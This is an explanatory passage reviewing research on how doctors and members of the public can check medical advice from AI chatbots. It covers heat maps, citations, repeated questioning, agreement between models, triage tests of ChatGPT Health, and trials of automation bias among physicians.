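An explanation gives the reader something to check. If the AI explains its diagnosis partly by the patient's lack of fever, but his chart shows 39°C, the doctor can catch the mistake before she settles on a diagnosis. But wrong answers can also come with plausible explanations.

In medical imaging, a model's explanation has often been a heat map highlighting the parts of the image that most influenced it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether image-based explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients who were struggling to breathe, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points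 without explanations and 4.4 with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The loss was about two points smaller with explanations, a difference that chance could easily account for.

A heat map can show that a model relied on the wrong part of an image, but not whether it interpreted the right part correctly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

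LLMs can explain their answers in words, which should be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
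|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues' results give only limited support to their view that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists tell good advice from bad. Part of the gain may reflect better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where it was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference, although that comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most. The radiologists also accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. When the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 94.0% of the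 time if the reasoning contained mistakes and 90.8% if it didn't, so they don't seem to have been judging the diagnosis by the reasoning.

A ranked list of five possible diagnoses can look complete, and a radiologist who is busy comparing them may not think of a sixth. A doctor who gets such a list should ask what is missing before asking which diagnosis fits best.

The features of an explanation that convince people also differ from those that predict a right answer. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were signs that the AI was right, but players put more trust in explanations that quoted the question or superficially resembled it. Players did abandon wrong answers 12% more often when they had an explanation that pointed to specific clues. For the man, a useful explanation would say which of his symptoms make an emergency less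 likely and why. If it only repeats his symptoms and reassures him, he has nothing to check.

### Citations

Citations should be the easiest kind of explanation to check, because the reader can open the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use them. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions from published sources. It searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, and searches up to two more times if it rates the results as insufficient. It passes the ten best passages to an LLM, which answers the question and lists the passages it used. For the experiment with doctors, the LLM was Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could run on its own computers.

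Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The study invitation hadn't mentioned that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
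|---|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| **Wrong alone** | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| **Total** | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

In 171 decisions, the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right. The physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them, so RAIR was 64.3%. In another 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, so RSR was 64.6%. Physicians overturned 23 right answers in total, including 17 in this second group. The other six must have come from questions that CORA also got right, and Chanda and colleagues don't explain why physicians changed those answers.

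These averages conceal a large difference between answers with and without a citation that the physician considered supportive.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right, physician first wrong:** switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **CORA wrong, physician first right:** kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

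When physicians thought a citation supported CORA, they adopted its right answers more than twice as often, but their resistance to its wrong answers fell from 92% to 35%.

It was reasonable for them to be swayed. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and by majority vote, at least one citation supported CORA's answer in 154 of them. CORA was right in 92.9% of those and 65.8% of the rest. These percentages imply that a supportive citation accompanied 143 of its 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%). By the odds rule, a supportive citation raised the odds that CORA was right from 7:1 to 13:1.

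A supportive citation was also a good reason to follow CORA when it and the physician disagreed. Where exactly one of them was right and the physician saw support in the citation, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions. If giving up a right answer does as much harm as keeping a wrong one, switching to CORA's answer is the better choice. Keeping her own answer is better only if giving up a right one is more than about five times as harmful (121 ÷ 23), as it might be if CORA had advised leaving a possible melanoma alone.

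When physicians saw no support, they were too reluctant to switch to CORA's answer. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but they switched in only 17 of the 50. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), 36 more than the physicians. That isn't a reason to follow it in a clinic. The questions came from public exam collections that the LLM may have seen in training, and the test included only those for which CORA's search had found enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set. On free-text questions about newly published cases, whose answers are harder to guess, CORA with Llama 4 was right 62.2% of the time.

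The study can't show that citations caused physicians to switch to CORA's answers. Support wasn't randomly assigned; each physician rated it after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted her first answer may have been more likely both to call a passage supportive and to switch. The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise because they are based on 48 decisions, and the 95% interval around the 35% is 17% to 53%. No group saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered its own answers without CORA, so some of the 11.8-point gain may come from reconsidering the answer.

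Other research makes a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues point to an experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in an LLM's answers even when the researchers had picked them at random. They also cite an assessment which found that LLMs' medical citations often failed to support the claims they accompanied, and sometimes contradicted them.

A cited passage can be on the right subject without supporting the answer. One question in the study involved telling apart two forms of rosacea, a skin condition of the face. A passage about rosacea in general would look relevant but fit both answers equally well. The reader has to find a sentence that favours the given answer over its closest alternative. Without one, the citation adds almost nothing.

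### Asking again

An LLM's answer can change from one attempt to the next, so a user can learn something by repeating the question. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turn this into a series of four tests for a recommendation between two options. For the man, they might look like this:

1. He asks the same question several times.
2. He changes the wording but not the decision, for example by putting "stay at home" before "go to hospital".
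3. He makes the situation more specific, by adding that he is 58 and smokes.
4. He widens or shifts it, by asking about chest tightness in general or about a related symptom.

Vardi and Sedoc treat a recommendation as unsupported if it changes in the first or second test. They call its support conditional if it first changes in the third test, basic if it changes only in the fourth, and strong if it never changes.

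If the answer changes in the third test, that isn't necessarily a fault, because his age and smoking should affect the advice. The change shows him which missing facts the first answer depended on. This may be the most useful thing an ordinary user can learn from asking again.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the tests on 40 questions that experts had sorted by how widely a recommendation should hold. For each of six AI models, the average test result never fell as the experts' categories got broader, and the trend was statistically significant for five. On 100 other questions, people tended to agree with each other more about recommendations that did better in the tests. But neither result shows that those recommendations were correct, since a program that always replied "probably not an emergency" would pass all four tests. Vardi and Sedoc treat correctness as a separate matter.

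Asking only a few times also misses a lot of inconsistency. If a chatbot gives one answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer 10% of the time, four answers will all agree about 66% of the time. The man should start a new conversation each time, because a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. He should also decide in advance how many times to ask. Otherwise, if he hopes to stay at home, he may stop asking as soon as he gets the answer he wants.

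### Agreement between models

When a second AI model gives the same answer as the first, the answer is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent, they will both be right about 810 times and will choose the same wrong option only about three times. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 80 questions and choose the same wrong option on 70 of them. They agree on 950 answers, of which 70 (7.4%) are wrong, which is only slightly better than the first model's error rate of 10%.

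Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected from random guessing. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture were more likely to share errors, and so were more accurate models. Consulting the two best models available may therefore not solve the problem.

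In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of them. The rate of shared errors may be different for medical questions, but models that learned from much the same medical text could easily share misconceptions about medicine too.

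Disagreement is more informative, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a warning signal based on several models' opinions. An earlier trial from the same group, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had found that flawed advice lowered the performance of physicians trained to use AI. In the new trial, 72 such physicians worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

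The trial's control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numerical rating with a traffic light beside each recommendation. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

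According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the traffic light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. GPT-5.1 was also the model that gave the advice, while the other two models came from other developers.

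This system would fail when all three models make the same error. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80% and it recommends the wrong drug. If it rates its recommendation at 90% but the other two models rate it at 60% and 55%, the average is about 68% and the light turns red. If the other two make the same error and both rate it at 95%, the average is about 93% and the light is orange, as it would be for many correct recommendations.

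The traffic light's task was probably easier in the trial than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors that GPT-5.1 rated. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would have to flag its own mistakes, and the other two models might be prone to the same ones. We also can't tell how much of the gain came from the traffic light, because the same physicians saw the overall accuracy figure. Still, it is encouraging that a simple warning improved the reasoning of physicians who were free to ignore it.

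Tundra Space's *Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation* describes a planned Chinese trial that would refer an LLM's answers to clinicians when different models disagree, when a model contradicts itself after being asked the same question again, or when a critique of its reasoning turns up flaws. Using disagreement to decide which answers a person should review makes sense, but a wrong answer could go unreviewed because the models agreed on it.

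### An independent check

All the signals so far depend on what the user typed. If a man types "chest feels tight, should I worry" and leaves out the pain in his left arm, the chatbot can give a confident, consistent and well-cited answer that three other models agree with, and still be wrong about him. A heart tracing or a blood test adds evidence that doesn't depend on what he typed.

A check is independent if it can give a different answer from the AI's when the AI is wrong. Someone might check a drug dose against the official label, or a claim about a patient's history against the original record rather than an AI summary of it. A web search is less independent than it seems if it leads to the same page the chatbot drew on, or to another AI-generated answer.

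People's judgments can also lose their independence. When a colleague is asked whether she agrees with the software's diagnosis of pneumonia, she starts from that diagnosis, as the specialists in the PreA trial did. Suppose the software is wrong about 10 patients in 100, and a colleague who sees only the patients' details would notice eight of those errors. If she notices only four after seeing the software's answers, six errors remain instead of two.

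Agreement can also reinforce a person's own mistakes. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, when one AI teammate repeated the human players' wrong answer, the players failed to adopt a correct AI suggestion 64.5% of the time. A doctor who reaches the same diagnosis as her software may take this as independent confirmation, although the same unusual presentation may have misled them both. In Chanda and colleagues' data, no physician ended up with the right answer in the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, which suggests that shared mistakes are hard to correct.

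### An order of checks

The quicker checks come first below because independent checks take the most effort. This order is a sensible way to apply the evidence, but it hasn't been tested.

1. **Decide whether the answer could change what you do.** If the risk is already high enough to act on, act without asking. Someone with chest pain and other warning signs of a heart attack should get emergency help, whatever a chatbot might say.
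2. **Write down your own answer first, if you have one.** It will be harder to do honestly after you have seen the AI's.
3. **Check the facts the AI used.** Look for anything wrong or missing, then add it and ask again.
4. **Open the source it cites.** Find the sentence that favours this answer over the most likely alternative. If you can't find one, treat the answer as having no citation.
5. **Ask again in a new conversation, with the options in a different order.** If the answer changes, don't rely on either version. If it stays the same, you have learned only that it is stable.
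6. **Try a model from a different developer, mainly to look for disagreement.** Take disagreement as a reason to stop and check, and don't give agreement much weight.
7. **If a mistake would be serious, get an independent check.** Use a measurement, an original record or a person who hasn't seen the AI's answer. If none is available in time, choose the option that would do less harm if the AI turned out to be wrong.

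## Members of the public who ask an AI directly

Few people who ask a chatbot about a symptom will work through a list of checks. The man with the tight chest will probably type a sentence or two, read the reply and decide what to do. Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps people like him by giving one to some of them, leaving others to manage as usual, and comparing their decisions.

### A randomized trial with the public

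Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, report a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider.

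Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a level of care and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. They were randomly assigned to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

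When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. People using the models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

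The models were much better at naming conditions than at judging urgency. On their own they picked the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice would still have chosen the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten. The trial found that chatbots gave people no advantage over searching the web when deciding what care to seek, but it didn't show that chatbots made those decisions worse.

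### Where the information was lost

The share of cases with a relevant condition fell at two points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first fall came partly from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant whose scenario was gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which did little to prompt the model to mention anything else.

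The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain the difference. In another conversation, the model recommended Australia's emergency number to someone in the UK.

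The second fall is harder to attribute to the models, because they had already mentioned a relevant condition. When a model mentioned one, the participant named a relevant condition at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, with 34.0% of them right. Participants listed an average of 1.33, with 38.7% of them right, so they chose among the suggestions little better than chance.

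*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Germany in which 600 laypeople read a real patient's description of symptoms and said what they would do, before and after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a purpose-built symptom checker. The researchers had entered the whole description into the tools themselves, so the advice didn't depend on how well participants described the symptoms. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's advice but barely changed among those who saw ChatGPT's (54.8% before and 54.2% after). A good tool can therefore improve laypeople's decisions, but giving ChatGPT a complete description wasn't enough to do so. In interviews with 24 other people, some felt overwhelmed by information, and some accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already knew.

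Both experiments took place in 2024, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Newer ones may well lose less information at the start. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions. They are also more likely to hedge, which could make it harder for a user to pick out the advice that matters.

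Better test scores alone wouldn't show that the problem has gone. In several of Bean and colleagues' comparisons, a model scored above 80% on relevant exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with an AI that played the patient, it chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the human participants did, and the simulated results barely predicted the human ones. The trial's percentages describe 2024, and updating them would require testing current models with real people, but people will still not know which of their symptoms matter, however good the model is.

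### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on a product people actually use, although the test involved no users. The researchers collected 960 responses within four days of ChatGPT Health's launch in January. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms.

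ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had decided beforehand which answers were correct. They accepted only one level in half the cases and either of two neighbouring levels in the rest.

In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home, mostly by telling them to see a doctor within weeks and never by sending them to the emergency department. It was most accurate for cases of intermediate urgency, at 93% for those that could wait weeks and 77% for those that needed a doctor within two days.

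ChatGPT Health did not recommend going to the emergency room in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to four test cases that required it. Healthcare Brew (2026) described this as a failure to tell "users" to go, but the test involved no users. The four cases covered two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The chatbot missed the emergency in 28 of 32 responses about asthma (88%) but only 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis (16%). In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, it missed none in 128 responses. Including those responses would have lowered the overall rate to 17%. Neither the 52% nor the 17% is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in ordinary use, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

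A comment from a friend or relative, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", affected the recommended level of care only in borderline cases. The level shifted in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% of those without. Of the 32 shifts that followed a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Some comments were false alarms rather than reassurance, and only 21 of all 40 shifts, with or without a comment, were towards less urgent care. Digital Health Insights therefore overstated the result when it called the model "easily persuaded" by friends and family. Still, a shift of one level in a borderline case can decide whether someone goes to hospital that night.

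The test also covered people with suicidal thoughts, for whom ChatGPT Health can display a banner linking to 988, the US crisis line. The banner appeared in only 4 of 14 written cases, and more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one. A missing banner doesn't mean that a crisis isn't serious. People in the US can call or text 988 directly.

### The dispute over the test

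OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a recommendation from a single message. The company also said, according to Gizmodo, that such questions can change the assessment of risk. The test ruled out follow-up questions by instructing the model to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information.

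Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). In their first study, they gave five leading models an asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper concluded from this study that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures.

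The current version adds a closer replication that partly reverses that conclusion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the original 60 cases in four formats, with the same medical facts in each. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the free-text answers.

| Format | All cases: within the accepted range | Four emergency cases: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
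| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time the models did worse on emergencies when they answered freely. But in the patient-style version, every free answer scored as under-triage had advised same-day care. The scale has no level for "today", so these answers were scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. Across all the patient-style cases, 60% of free answers made urgent action depend on something the patient still had to check or report, but the test ended before any patient could reply.

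Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health itself. They compared each case with variants of itself, so they could show whether one added comment changed the advice, but they couldn't estimate the share of all emergencies the product would miss. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the measured share of missed emergencies can triple depending on the format of the question and the scoring. They didn't test ChatGPT Health, which isn't available in their region. Because each format produced new answers, they also can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

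OpenAI's objection is a good reason not to quote 52% as the product's error rate, but it is weak evidence that the product is safe. Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial could send as many messages as they liked and still did no better than the control group. A follow-up question helps only if the patient answers it correctly. A plan that depends on a blood sugar reading is sensible if the patient has a meter and will use it, but much less so if they would read "get seen today" late at night and go to bed.

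Doctors also disagreed about the asthma case, in which a patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay, but the physician co-author who checked a sample of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results thought the emergency department wasn't the only defensible answer. Anyone whose rescue inhaler has stopped working should go to the emergency department, since a needless trip does far less harm than a fatal asthma attack.

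### A supervised chatbot before a clinic visit

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an LLM system that interviews patients, has been tested with real patients and many more safeguards. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at a primary care clinic in Boston. A hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician there. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary beforehand.

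A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was distressed or in danger. The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke up three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

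Eight weeks later, reviewers compared AMIE's suggestions with the final diagnosis in each patient's record. The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion for 56% of patients, among its first three for 75%, and among its first seven for 90%. These figures probably overstate AMIE's accuracy somewhat, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and many of the clinicians who made the final diagnoses had already seen AMIE's list.

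The patients reported high satisfaction, and clinicians said that the output helped them prepare. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a paper questionnaire or a call from a nurse would have done as well. The patients were also a selected group, because clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded people who had mental health complaints, were known to be pregnant or had no device other than a phone. The researchers switched AMIE to a faster model halfway through, so the results cover more than one version.

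Every patient in the study was already due to see a clinician, as in the PreA trial, so the results support using a chatbot to prepare for a visit but not to decide whether one is needed.

### Whether warnings help people decide

Most chatbots carry a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller advice works better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either that disclaimer alone or a series of cards, each explaining one risk with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some people saw risks specific to health, and some also saw an explanation of how LLMs produce such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five sample conversations.

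The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. The explanations of how LLMs work made no significant difference. People who saw the cards became less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition, but they still preferred the chatbot for companionship.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who knew more about AI, those who saw the cards were more confident than those who saw only the disclaimer. People who knew less lost more trust and didn't become more confident.

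That isn't necessarily a failure, because among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood LLMs least were the most trusting and confident. The cards therefore corrected the trust of the people who most needed it. But the experiment measured how people felt about their decisions, not whether the decisions were right, and a general drop in trust can put people off good answers as well as bad ones. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people how to respond. A useful warning would probably say which questions suit a chatbot and where to take the others.

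### Which questions suit a chatbot

Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. They ask it for very different things, and a wrong answer does far more harm in some cases than in others.

Many people upload test results and ask what they mean. None of the studies above measured how well chatbots explain a report, but the risk is usually low, because the reader can look up a term elsewhere and doesn't have to act on the explanation. It is reasonable to rely on a chatbot for the meaning of a word or the purpose of a test. Telling the reader that a result is nothing to worry about is different, because it advises them not to seek care. In one of the asthma responses, ChatGPT Health correctly explained that a slightly raised carbon dioxide level was an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing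 well enough, but then reasoned that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure and advised waiting for an appointment.

The best-supported use of AI by patients is preparing for a doctor's visit, with evidence from AMIE and the PreA trial in China. A patient can ask a chatbot to organize her symptoms and suggest questions for the doctor, who can then correct any mistakes. She should treat its list of possible diagnoses as things to ask about, since even AMIE's first choice was wrong for 44% of patients. She should also keep the appointment even if the chatbot reassures her.

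The evidence is most worrying for decisions about how urgently to seek care, which people often make when no clinic is open. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients on urgency, cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five involved someone's own symptoms or condition, and questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night.

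For this decision, the evidence supports seeking care more urgently on a chatbot's advice, but not less urgently. A chatbot's advice to go to the emergency department is a good reason to go, because ChatGPT Health didn't send any of the clearly minor cases there. Being told that a worrying symptom can wait isn't enough reason to wait, because the emergencies missed in the test were the less obvious ones, which people are also least likely to recognise themselves. The threshold calculation supports the same conclusion for the man with the tight chest, since nobody has shown that a chatbot's reassurance is reliable enough to bring his risk below the level at which he should go in.

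The risks and benefits are different for someone with little access to care. Digital Health Insights reports that ChatGPT gets more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Suppose a woman in one of these places has no insurance and would otherwise wait and see. An alarming answer might get her to hospital in time, while a reassuring one would leave her no worse off unless it stopped her from going when she got worse. She can guard against that by asking which changes would mean she should go at once, writing them down, and setting a time to check for them.

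Advice to see a doctor is weaker evidence that she needs care, and following it would be expensive for her. ChatGPT Health gave this advice in most of the cases that needed only home care, so before paying for an appointment she could ask a pharmacist or a free nurse line whether she needs one. She could also check a good public health website for free. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the control group did at least as well with such sources as the other participants did with chatbots.

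Official symptom checkers make mistakes too. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the NHS 111 online checker on written cases, five of them emergencies. Both chatbots directed all five to the emergency department, while the NHS checker referred one, a sudden form of glaucoma, to a nurse by phone. Five cases are too few to rank the tools. A nurse who calls back can ask further questions and catch the mistake, a check that someone using a chatbot alone doesn't have.

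Nothing in these studies supports changing treatment on a chatbot's advice alone, for example by stopping a medicine or doubling a dose. AMIE drafted treatment plans, but the researchers didn't show them to patients or clinicians, even with a physician watching. Reviewers later rated the plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The harm from a wrong change may take weeks to appear, and the patient may attribute it to the illness. A pharmacist can usually check a proposed change in a few minutes without an appointment, so relying on the chatbot alone is hard to justify even for people who can't easily see a doctor.

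### What to tell the chatbot

People can avoid some of the problems seen in Bean and colleagues' trial by describing their symptoms more fully. "Do I have a bladder infection?" is a yes-or-no question. A more useful message would be: "I'm 34 and not pregnant. It has burned when I pee since yesterday morning. Tonight I got a pain in my right side, below the ribs, and my temperature is 38.6°C. I've vomited once. I take no medicines. What could this be, what is the most dangerous possibility, and where should I go and by when?"

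A woman asking a chatbot about her symptoms should give her age, when each symptom began, where the pain is and what has changed, without suggesting a diagnosis. She should also mention any other health conditions, anything she has already tried and whether it helped, and whether any symptom came on suddenly. If her sister thinks it's probably nothing, she should leave that out. Asking the chatbot what other information would help may bring up a symptom she hadn't thought worth mentioning.

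Measurements mainly help an AI recognise when someone doesn't need a doctor. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding findings such as vital signs and blood tests raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because the system stopped sending people with minor illnesses to a doctor. The findings didn't help it recognise emergencies, and it under-triaged slightly more often with them, though that could be chance. A normal temperature or oxygen reading is therefore no reason to dismiss a symptom that is alarming in itself.

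If the next step in the reply depends on a check, such as a blood sugar reading, she should do the check straight away and report the result. If she can't, she should take the more urgent of the two options. If the reply lists several places to go, she can ask which one to go to now.

A message like this takes several minutes to write, and some symptoms are too urgent for that delay. The man with the tight chest, like anyone with trouble breathing or sudden weakness on one side, should call the emergency number first.

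## Professionals who work alongside an AI

Unlike the man at home, a doctor who reads "probably not an emergency" can examine the patient and overrule the software. Hospitals often treat this as the main safeguard, assuming that a trained person who looks at every answer will catch the AI's mistakes.

Whether she reduces errors depends on how often she corrects the AI when it is wrong and how often she overrules it when it is right. Suppose the software is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and she corrects half of its 100 mistakes. That removes 50 errors. If she also overrules 6% of its 900 right answers, she adds 54, and the pair does slightly worse than the software alone. Her review lowers the number of errors only if

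share of right answers she overrules < share of wrong answers she corrects × (wrong answers ÷ right answers)

The limit on needless overrulings is about 5.6% for this software and about 1% for software that is right 98% of the time, even if she still catches half of the mistakes. It is therefore hard for a reviewer to improve on a very accurate AI. However, the rule treats all errors as equally bad. If each needless overruling leads only to an extra blood test, she can make many more of them and still do more good than harm.

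### When the advice is wrong

Training might help professionals notice bad advice. Qazi and colleagues studied AI-trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 2025 trial that preceded their work on traffic-light warnings. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

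Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

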